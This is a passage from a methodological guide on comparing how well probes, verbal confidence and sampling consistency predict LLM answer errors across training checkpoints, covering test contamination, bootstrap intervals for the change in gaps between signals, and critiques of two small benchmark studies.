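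A probe may learn to recognise questions from the model's training data instead of correct answers. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports linear probes that distinguished text in a model's training data from other text with an AUROC of up to 0.78, well above a baseline that used only the text. Suppose half the test questions were in the training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the rest. A probe that perfectly detected which questions were in the training data, and detected nothing else, would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.75. A probe that detected them with an AUROC of 0.78 would still reach about 0.64. On questions that weren't in the training data, both probes would score 0.5, which is chance.

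*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also found that probes for true statements got worse when superficial changes made the statements less like the training data. This makes it plausible that error probes detect which test questions were in the training data, but it doesn't show that they do.

### When 100 questions become familiar

Take the running example of 1,000 answers again. Suppose a later checkpoint memorises 100 of the middle-score questions, 60 of which the earlier checkpoint got right and 40 wrong. All 100 answers are now correct and have a high score. The cells show correct and wrong answers:

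| Score | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | The other 900 questions, both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 475 / 25 | 575 / 25 | 475 / 25 |
| Middle | 180 / 120 | 120 / 80 | 120 / 80 |
| Low | 40 / 160 | 40 / 160 | 40 / 160 |
| Accuracy | 69.5% | 73.5% | 70.6% |
| AUROC | 0.857 | 0.885 | 0.874 |

The signal appears to improve by 0.028, but on the other 900 questions it is exactly as good as before.

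Suppose all three signals gave the earlier checkpoint's answers the same scores but react differently to the memorised questions. Verbal confidence moves these questions to the high group and has an AUROC of 0.885. The probe leaves them in the middle group and has an AUROC of 0.858. Consistency moves them to the low group, as it might for long solutions, and has an AUROC of 0.796. All three still have an AUROC of 0.874 on the other 900 questions, so exposure to the test questions accounts for the whole difference between them.

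A model can also memorise wrong answers, for instance from a website that published the test with a faulty answer key. It may then repeat the error with high confidence in every sample. The probe may not help either, since Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling an answer, not whether the answer is true. If 15 of the 100 memorised answers in the example are wrong and all 100 have a high score, AUROC is back at 0.857. With 20 wrong, it falls to 0.848.

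If the test's answer key contains the error, the grader will mark the memorised answer correct. Exposure then seems to improve both the model and its signals. Human auditors can catch this by looking up the facts.

### Exposure from pre-training and from later stages

If test questions were in the pre-training data, the base model and every checkpoint derived from it were trained on them. This can make the ranking of signals wrong at every checkpoint, even if the effects partly cancel when researchers measure how one signal changed between checkpoints. Questions that first appear in the SFT data affect only the SFT checkpoint and later ones, so they also distort the measured change.

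Shared exposure to test questions doesn't necessarily affect every checkpoint equally, because models forget. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted text at different phases of pre-training and found that models could forget it without continued exposure. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, models that had seen few copies of the test set became better at predicting its solutions, while those that had seen more than ten became worse.

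For Olmo 3, test questions entered the training data at a single stage. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the RL data for the Instruct model. Comparing the DPO and final Instruct checkpoints on those puzzles would therefore have mixed the effect of RL with the effect of having seen the puzzles in training. The developers have since fixed the error.

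But RL on test questions may have little effect if the data doesn't include solutions to imitate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with and without test questions at each stage. These are its average accuracies on six benchmarks:

| SFT data | RL data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4% |
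| With test questions and solutions | None | 47.2% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% |
| Clean | With test questions | 39.7% |

Exposure to test questions during SFT added 8.8 points, while exposure during a short RL run, where the model received rewards for its own answers, produced no measurable gain. So it's useful to record the training stage at which a question appeared and whether a solution came with it.

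### Why model rankings can survive when signal rankings don't

Contamination seems to change model rankings less than one might expect. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) uses published results from 47 public models and 74 models that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions. It compares accuracy on original and reworded questions, because a model that has memorised the original wording should do better on the originals.

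Fine-tuning on the test questions raised this gap by 18.7 percentage points on average, while fine-tuning on the benchmark's training questions left it almost unchanged. But among the public models, the rankings on original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark combinations showed a clear advantage on both of the study's checks. The method could detect changes in ranking, since two of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 and 10 places on GSM8K when scored on the reworded questions.

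The result may not apply to every benchmark or to newer models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that scores fall and model rankings change on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to avoid contamination. Xiao and Cheng themselves warn that RL can hide memorisation in reasoning models.

Contamination can change the ranking of error signals even when it doesn't change the ranking of models by accuracy. If all 47 models have memorised the same questions, their accuracies rise together and the order stays the same. The three signals at one checkpoint also share the same exposed questions, but memorisation can affect each signal differently, as in the example above. The gaps between signals may also be small, so a change of 0.03 in AUROC could reverse the order of two signals.

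### Deliberate exposure measures the effect

Comparing exposed with unexposed questions is unreliable when the two groups differ in difficulty. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this by comparing results on the same questions with and without exposure. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options and a correct answer that depended on a private code. Two versions of each model then learned the answers to opposite halves of the tasks, so exactly one version had seen the answer to each task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language.

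None of these experiments measured the AUROC of probes, verbal confidence and consistency for predicting errors with and without exposure, and no published study seems to have done so. The evidence above covers confidence, agreement between samples and familiarity in hidden states separately, so we can't use it to determine which of the three signals exposure favours overall.

The Hubble models would allow such a test. They come in pairs with the same training, except that one model in each pair also saw test questions, including factual questions from PopQA. The researchers randomly assigned how many copies of each question to insert, from 0 to 256. One could compute all three signals for both models in a pair and compare their AUROCs on the inserted questions, using the questions with 0 copies as a check. This would measure only the effect of exposure during pre-training. To measure the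 effect of exposure during post-training, researchers could fine-tune two copies of an assistant on opposite halves of a test, as Singh did.

### Search the training data when it is public

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for the test questions. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for 13-token sequences that also appear in 15 benchmarks. Six benchmarks, including HumanEval and two parts of MATH, had an overlap of 7 to 30%, and the other nine had 2% or less. Pre-training data has to be searched separately. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge in DCLM-baseline, a public collection of web text.

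A developer may filter test questions out of some training stages more thoroughly than others. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their filtering for Olmo 3 on the middle stage, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training.

Searches for identical text miss reworded copies. MBPP, a set of programming problems, was among the nine benchmarks with little overlap in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent of every MBPP problem when they searched Olmo 3's data by meaning. No single standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they had found for two programming benchmarks. Searches for long sequences can also miss short questions. The Hungerford question has only five words, so a 13-token search would probably miss it. A search for "Hungerford" near "England" would find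 it, along with many ordinary pages about the town.

A model is supposed to learn facts from those ordinary pages, so they are not harmful contamination. Exposed test questions are a problem because the model may answer them better than the questions users will ask. The test AUROC is then a less reliable guide to how well a signal will work in use.

Removing exposed questions doesn't always leave a clean test, because training on some of a benchmark's questions can also inflate accuracy and confidence on the rest. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Wang and colleagues found that contaminated reasoning models became more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen.

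Removing exposed questions can also change the difficulty of the test. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulations that dropping these questions recovers the right accuracy if exposure is random. If harder questions are more often exposed, the remaining test is too easy. In the running example, the 900 unexposed questions allow a fair comparison between checkpoints, but the AUROC on them is 0.874, higher than the earlier checkpoint's 0.857 on the full test.

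Repeating an analysis on questions without signs of exposure is still a useful check. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models remained overconfident on 4,188 responses that showed no evidence of contamination. If a question appeared at any training stage, researchers comparing checkpoints should drop it for all of them, so that every checkpoint is tested on the same questions.

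### Detect exposure from the model's behaviour

If the training data is private, researchers can look for signs of memorisation in the model's outputs. Most methods check whether the model gives the test text unusually high probability. Wei, Li and colleagues found that such methods almost perfectly distinguished questions in the training data from unseen ones when the data contained 64 or 256 copies of each question, but did barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56) when it contained one.

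Post-training makes detection harder. Wang and colleagues could detect exposure during SFT fairly well, with an average AUROC of about 0.73 for several methods. After RL on clean questions, detection became less accurate, although the model still scored 5 points higher than one trained only on clean data. A detector might flag a question at the SFT checkpoint and miss it at the RL checkpoint. If each checkpoint's flagged questions were removed separately, the two checkpoints would then be scored on different questions.

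Similarity between samples is an especially poor filter for this comparison. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) warns that it produces false alarms on multiple-choice questions, where answers have little room to vary. After post-training, assistants also tend to give similar answers each time they are asked a question, whether or not it was in their training data. Removing questions with near-identical samples would remove many of the answers that score highest on consistency.

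Another test gives the model only part of a question. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses, for example, the first 60% of a problem and checks whether the model's continuation contains the right answer. This can reveal memorised mathematics problems, because the missing part usually contains information needed to solve them. The test is less useful for short factual questions such as the Hungerford question, where the first 60% is "Which country is" and could continue in many ways.

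### Reword the questions or write new ones

Rewording test questions works well against memory of their exact text. Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased problems that their small models had memorised, and accuracy fell to almost zero. But a model may have learned the answer independently of the wording. In Singh's experiment, exposure still raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording, almost as much as on the original tasks.

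Rewording can also change the test itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of modifying questions on ten models and five benchmarks. They measured two properties:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, correct or wrong, before and after the modification.
- Resistance is the share of modified questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original test.

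No method significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks compared with leaving the questions unchanged, and none did well on both resistance and fidelity. Low fidelity is a particular problem when comparing error signals. If a rewrite makes 50 easy questions harder and 50 hard ones easier, accuracy may stay the same, but AUROC can change because different answers are now wrong.

New questions offer stronger protection if they are written after the data cutoff of the latest checkpoint, including its post-training data. They should mostly cover older facts, since no checkpoint can be expected to answer questions about events after its cutoff. They should also match the old test in subject and difficulty. Comparing older models with newer ones on an existing test is not a good substitute. Xiao and Cheng found that in one collection of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model that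 predated them, and in a larger collection the few clean models were much weaker than the rest.

| Control | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search for overlap | Public training data from every stage | Misses many reworded copies |
| Detection from outputs | Usually access to token probabilities | Weak after few copies, and weaker after RL |
| Reworded questions | A check that meaning and difficulty stay the same | The model may still know the answer |
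| New questions | Known cutoffs and time to write them | May differ in difficulty from the old test |
| Deliberate exposure | The ability to train a model | Measures a chosen amount of exposure, not the real amount |

For an open model such as Olmo 3, it is practical to search the training data for overlap and also test on a few hundred new questions. For a closed model, new questions are the better choice. In either case, it is best to report the AUROCs of all three signals side by side for the original test and the cleaner one. If a signal leads only on the original test, the reason may be that the model saw those questions in training, or that the two tests differ in difficulty.

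### Keep the probe's training and test questions apart

Probes can also be contaminated by overlap between their own training and test questions. To prevent this, each reworded question used to check for memorisation should be in the same set, training or test, as its original, like any other rephrasing.

This kind of leak usually raises a probe's score, but it can also lower it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset in which each example appears twice, once with a text that contradicts the model's memory and once without. The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels. With a random split of the rows, a probe at one layer had an accuracy of 0.244, far below chance, because it gave many test rows the label of their near-copy in the training set. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised accuracy at that layer to 0.56. A leaky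 split can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong layer.

Developers can legitimately use a benchmark's official training questions in post-training. If a probe is trained on those questions and tested on the benchmark's test questions, the assistant may have seen the first set but not the second. It would then make fewer errors on the first set, and perhaps different ones, while the base model's errors would be similar on both. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by drawing the probe's training and test questions from a single set that neither model was trained on.

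## Test whether the order of the signals has changed

Suppose a probe's AUROC falls from 0.80 in a base model to 0.76 in the assistant trained from it, while the AUROC of consistency falls from 0.78 to 0.66. Both signals got worse at ranking answers, but the probe's lead grew from 0.02 to 0.10. Researchers have to test the change in this lead to learn whether post-training changed the order of the signals.

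### The difference of gaps

The quantity to test is the gap between two signals at the new checkpoint minus the gap at the old one:

D = (probe − consistency at the new checkpoint) − (probe − consistency at the old checkpoint).

In the example, D is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The positive D means that the probe's lead grew, but the order didn't change, since the probe was ahead at both checkpoints. The order changes only if the gap is positive at one checkpoint and negative at the other.

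Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, computed 16 error signals from the same answers and the same five samples per question. These are average AUROCs over their question-answering datasets for two sizes of Qwen3:

| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| Consistency | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.619 | 0.644 |

The probe leads at both sizes, but its lead over consistency shrinks by 0.07. Verbal confidence and consistency swap places, although D for that pair is only 0.02. Someone who looked only at the order would report the smaller change and miss the larger one. The study used one random seed and excluded abstentions, so part of either change could come from randomness in probe training or from scoring the two sizes on different questions.

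It's also a mistake to test the gap at each checkpoint separately and compare which results are significant. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), a score read from the first token of the answer had a clear lead over agreement in meaning for Mistral on PopQA (p < 0.001), but not for Llama on TriviaQA (p = 0.105). This isn't evidence that the two leads differ, because the second could be just as large but measured less precisely. Comparing them requires a test of D.

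### Shared confounds may not cancel

Subtracting one signal's AUROC from the other's cancels any error that adds the same amount to both, but random grading mistakes shrink the gap between them. With the grader that mislabels 3% of answers, a true gap of 0.10 becomes 0.094 at a checkpoint with 60% accuracy and 0.063 at one with 95%. D is then −0.03 even though neither signal has changed.

Random grading mistakes preserve the order of the signals, but a biased grader can reverse it. A confound that mainly affects one signal, such as having too few errors to train the probe on, can also reverse the order.

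### How many errors the comparison needs

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the rarer class of answers. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give an approximate standard error for an AUROC of A with n_w wrong and n_c correct answers:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_w × n_c) }.

Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both score below one random correct answer. Q₂ is the probability that one random wrong answer scores below two random correct ones. If the scores follow a certain skewed distribution, Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A), where A is the AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711.

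With 1,000 questions and 400 errors, the standard error is √(53.4 / 240,000) = 0.015. With 30 errors, it is √(69.8 / 29,100) = 0.049. The 95% interval widens from about ±0.03 to ±0.10. Grading more correct answers would barely help, since even a million of them would leave the standard error at 0.049. A checkpoint with 97% accuracy would need about 320 errors, and so more than 10,000 questions, to bring the standard error back to 0.015.

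The formula isn't symmetric. Swapping correct and wrong answers changes the two results to 0.014 and 0.031, so the formula is good for planning but rough when one class is small. Methods that estimate the spread from the scores themselves avoid the assumed distribution. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* compares two of these methods and finds them so closely linked that the choice is a matter of preference. The placement method, one of the two, calculates the share of correct answers that score higher than each wrong answer, and does the reverse for each correct answer. It then calculates the standard error from how much these shares vary. For the running example of 1,000 answers, it gives 0.012, compared with 0.014 from the formula.

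The gap between two signals is more precise than these figures suggest, because both signals score the same answers. If a test happens to contain unusually obvious errors, both AUROCs rise together and the gap moves less. With standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r between the two AUROCs,

SE of the gap = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂).

Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), gives a table for finding r from the correlation between the scores.

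Now return to the gap that grew from 0.02 to 0.10. Assume that r is 0.5 at each checkpoint and that the two checkpoints' gaps are independent:

| Errors at the old checkpoint | Errors at the new checkpoint | D | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| 400 | 30 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |

In the second row, the probe's lead may not have grown at all. Even in the first row, the test isn't very sensitive, since detecting a D of 0.05 with 80% probability would take about 650 errors at each checkpoint.

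### A paired bootstrap over questions

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the one at hand. It suits D well because it handles all the correlations without a formula:

1. Draw questions from the test set with replacement until there are as many as before. Some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take everything that belongs to it: both checkpoints' answers and labels, and every signal's scores.
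3. Compute the AUROCs, the gap at each checkpoint and D.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the D values is the interval.

The second step is to pair the bootstrap. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that call software tools. It resamples whole tasks with all their observations and compares four signals (a probe, consistency and two token-probability scores) only on records that have a value for all four.

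A resample can contain no examples of the rarer class, which leaves AUROC undefined. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards such resamples, which is harmless if they are rare. With 200 answers, they make up about 0.6% of resamples if five answers are correct, but 37% if only one is. The number discarded is worth reporting, because a large number means there is too little data to estimate an AUROC.

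An interval for the gap often changes how a result should be interpreted. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts on 135 families of physics questions. Its AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of an entropy score, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The probe came out ahead in 72% of resamples, which is weak evidence and what one would expect from a lead much smaller than its margin of error.

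### Refit the probes and redraw the answers

Resampling only the test questions treats the probe as fixed. A different set of training questions would have produced a slightly different probe, and the difference would be larger at a checkpoint with few errors to learn from. To account for this variation, each round should also draw a new set of training questions and repeat the whole fitting procedure, including the choice of layer.

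Researchers have to draw the training and test questions from separate pools. If they drew from one pool and split the sample afterwards, copies of the same question would end up in both sets. Repeated questions easily leak between sets even without a bootstrap. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tried splitting its data by solution instead of by problem, and 97.6% of the validation solutions then shared a problem with the training set. For the same reason, all copies of a training question belong in the same cross-validation fold.

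A resampled training set contains only about 63% of the original questions, so the refitted probes tend to be slightly worse than the original one, probably more so where errors are scarce. It's therefore better to calculate D from the original data and use the bootstrap only to estimate its standard deviation. The interval is then D ± 1.96 standard deviations.

The consistency score also depends on which ten answers the model happened to generate. To account for this, researchers can store 50 samples per question and draw ten of them without replacement in each round. Redrawing ten with replacement from the same ten can make the answers look more consistent than they were, because if all ten differ in meaning, a redraw contains only 6.5 different ones on average.

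If the probe's scores come from cross-validation, the rule for combining folds should be chosen in advance, because it can change which detector ranks first. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared detectors on 30 questions with long answers. Averaging over folds put one of the paper's own methods first, with an AUROC of 0.731. Pooling the scores across folds instead lowered that method's AUROC to 0.688, behind a rival with 0.728.

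### Correct for the number of comparisons

Three signals make three pairs, so with four datasets and three training stages there are 36 values of D to test. If nothing had changed, about two would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/36 = 0.0014, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

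Such small thresholds require many resamples. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) computes the p-value of a permutation test as (b + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of random shuffles and b is the number of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is barely small enough for 36 tests, so 10,000 shuffles are safer.

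Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real changes harder to detect. It is better to choose one main comparison before seeing any test results, such as how the difference between the probe and consistency changes from the base model to the final assistant, on all datasets together. The other comparisons can then be labelled exploratory, which is how both *The Detectability Gap* and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* describe their uncorrected analyses.

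### Four ways to equalise the checkpoints

A D that is clearly above zero may still come from a change in which errors remain. Suppose the old checkpoint makes 400 errors, half on questions that other models usually answer correctly ("easy") and half on questions they usually get wrong ("hard"). The new checkpoint makes only 30 errors, 3 easy and 27 hard. Both signals handle each type exactly as well as before:

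| Signal | AUROC, easy errors | AUROC, hard errors | All errors, old checkpoint | All errors, new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Consistency | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gap | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

(This assumes that the correct answers at the two checkpoints have the same spread of scores.) The probe's lead grows by 0.08 only because most of the remaining errors are of the type it handles better. There are four ways to deal with this, and in the example they give different gaps:

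| Method | Gap, old checkpoint | Gap, new checkpoint | Bias it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all shared questions | 0.02 | 0.10 | Attributes a new mix of errors to the signals |
| Match errors on difficulty | 0.10 | 0.10 | Outside models may find different questions hard |
| Reweight the new errors to the old mix | 0.02 | 0.02 | A few errors can decide the result |
| Keep questions with the same outcome at both | 0.10 | 0.10 | Leaves out corrected and newly wrong answers |

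Comparing the signals on all shared questions is the right choice for someone deciding which signal to use with the new assistant, because the probe is 0.10 better on the errors that assistant makes. The comparison becomes misleading when researchers cite the growth of the probe's lead as evidence about hidden states or sampling.

In **matching**, researchers pair each error at the new checkpoint with an error on a similarly difficult question at the old one, and do the same for correct answers. They rate difficulty by the share of outside models, say ten, that answer the question correctly. Pairing errors with correct answers would be a different test, because it would remove the part of a signal's performance that comes from tracking difficulty. The ratings shouldn't come from the two checkpoints, because a question the old checkpoint got wrong by bad luck would then look harder than it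 is. Outside models also bias the comparison if they resemble one checkpoint more than the other, for instance because they are all assistants.

**Reweighting** keeps every answer but counts some more than others. In the example, each hard error at the new checkpoint gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each easy one 0.5/0.1 = 5. The three easy errors then carry half of the total weight, and the 30 errors are only about as informative as 11 equally weighted ones. The weights have to depend on something like difficulty or the subject's popularity. Yang and colleagues used simpler weights for ECE, which match overall accuracy. Those weights don't change AUROC, because they give all wrong answers one weight and all correct answers another.

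Comparing only questions that both checkpoints answered correctly or both answered incorrectly requires no difficulty ratings. The gaps in the table assume that the 30 remaining errors were among the original 400. However, grading mistakes affect which questions are included, and a signal may have changed most on the excluded questions.

Three of the four methods correctly give a D of zero here, but their estimates of the lead differ because each applies to a different mix of errors. If D stays well above zero after matching, reweighting and restricting to the same outcomes, a change in the signals is the more likely explanation.

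Two checkpoints with the same overall accuracy can have a different mix of errors across datasets. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025), the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63% in the base model to 69% in the assistant on TriviaQA, but fell from 47% to 40% on Web Questions. In a test with 1,000 questions from each dataset, the two models would make almost the same number of errors (900 and 910), but the share from Web Questions would rise from 59% to 66%. Computing the gaps separately for each dataset keeps this shift from affecting the comparison.

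### A reversal based on 17 correct answers

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, report that the order of four error signals reverses between two assistants with 3 billion parameters each. They asked both models the same 200 TriviaQA questions and drew five samples per question. The brackets show 95% intervals:

| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between samples | 0.836 [0.746, 0.908] | 0.873 [0.767, 0.965] |
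| Contradictions between samples | 0.723 [0.543, 0.883] | 0.856 [0.720, 0.960] |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 [0.573, 0.838] | 0.887 [0.815, 0.946] |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 [0.499, 0.859] | 0.892 [0.798, 0.964] |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80. But four signals can be ordered in only 24 ways, and 4 of those have a correlation of −0.80 or lower with any given order. Two random orders would therefore have a correlation this low one time in six.

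The AUROCs are computed from very few correct answers, 12 for Llama and 5 for Qwen. On Qwen, the best and worst signals are 0.036 apart, which is less than the standard error of 0.05 to 0.10 that Hanley and McNeil's formula gives for an AUROC of 0.87, depending on which class is treated as positive. Each of Qwen's five correct answers is in a fifth of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so a single grading mistake could reorder the whole column.

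The labels may also be wrong. Llama's accuracy was 6%, but *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) measured 57.8% for the same model on TriviaQA, also without supplied texts. Mittal and Mittal compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, but such a large drop is more likely to come from a fault in generation or grading. If the grader wrongly rejected about half of all the answers, those mistakes can't have been random, because correcting for random mistakes would push the AUROC of word overlap above 1. They would have to depend on something that also affects the signals, such as answer length.

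Mittal and Mittal caught a similar problem on TruthfulQA, where they judged an accuracy of about 60% implausibly high after comparing it with published results. The same comparison on TriviaQA would have given them reason to doubt the 6% figure. They also argue that contamination would affect all four signals equally, but memorisation can affect signals differently.

The researchers acknowledge the small number of correct answers and call the result a counterexample rather than a general finding. Even "counterexample" is too strong, because the data is compatible with the same order in both models. But overlapping intervals don't prove that the signals are equally good, because the scores are paired. They have released the scores for each question, so a paired bootstrap of D is possible.

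### A benchmark with 18 undefined results

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six error signals on four assistants with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. AUROC was undefined for 18 of the 72 combinations of signal, assistant and dataset because three of the assistants made no errors on ARC-Challenge.

All five errors on that dataset came from the fourth model, SmolLM2. Within its answers, consistency had an AUROC of 0.778. Cherif also pooled the four models' answers and got 0.932. Pooling compares SmolLM2's 5 errors with 45 correct answers of its own and 150 from the other models. Given the 0.778 within SmolLM2, a pooled AUROC of 0.932 implies that its errors were less consistent than the other models' correct answers in about 98% of pairs. Much of the high score therefore comes from telling SmolLM2 apart from the other models. Pooling two checkpoints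 would cause the same problem.

The choice of average also decides which signal wins:

| Signal | All answers pooled | Average over defined settings |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ratings of its own claims | 0.688 | 0.627 |
| Consistency | 0.638 | 0.686 |

Cherif recommends the ratings as the default, but the difference between the averages in the second column has an interval from −0.123 to 0.014, so neither signal is clearly better. That interval comes from resampling nine settings rather than questions, so it leaves out the noise within each setting, which is large. On TruthfulQA, the four models gave only 14 correct answers in total, three or four each, and the benchmark's highest AUROC, 0.915, comes from one of these settings.

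Three of the six signals ranked answers the wrong way round, so Cherif reversed their scores after seeing the results. Choosing the better direction on the test questions inflates the AUROC of a useless signal, from 0.50 to 0.58 on average if the standard error is 0.10. One reversed signal still had a pooled AUROC of 0.454, so it would have scored 0.546 without the reversal. The direction should be fixed from the definition of the signal or from training questions.

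### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge whether the order of the signals changed:

- the numbers of correct, wrong, unanswered and unreadable replies, for each checkpoint and dataset
- the grader's error rates from a human audit, and published accuracies for the same models and datasets
- the prompt formats, the temperature, the number of samples and the moment at which each signal was read
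- the number of errors each probe was trained on, the rule for choosing its layer and the score of the text-only baseline
- the AUROC of every signal, the gap for every pair and D, all with intervals
- AUGRC, and the AUROCs on questions with unchanged outcomes and on questions without signs of exposure
- what the bootstrap redrew (test questions, training questions, samples) and how many resamples were discarded
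- the main comparison chosen in advance, and the number of other comparisons tried
- the scores and labels for each question, so that others can repeat the analysis

### The order of the checks

The checks that can rule out a comparison should come first, before anyone spends compute on probes and samples:

1. **Confirm that all signals predict the same label.** In Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probes had AUROCs of at least 0.90 while consistency stayed near 0.5. The labels belonged to answers supplied by the datasets, which the probes read but the sampled answers had nothing to do with.
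2. **Grade a few hundred answers per checkpoint and audit them.** An accuracy far from published figures is a reason to stop and look for a fault.
3. **Count the rarer class.** The standard error formula then shows whether the planned test could detect a change of the size that matters. If it couldn't, the test needs more questions.
4. **Test the formats.** Find out how often each checkpoint declines, gives an unreadable confidence or puts little probability on the permitted replies, and fix the prompts before going on.
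5. **Search for exposed questions** and mark them for every checkpoint.
6. **Make all remaining choices on training questions.** These are the layer, the penalty, the temperature, the direction of each score and the main comparison.
7. **Score the test questions once** and compute the gaps and D with the paired bootstrap.
8. **If D is clearly different from zero, look for the cause.** Repeat the comparison with matched difficulty, with the same outcomes, without exposed questions and with equal numbers of training errors for the probes.
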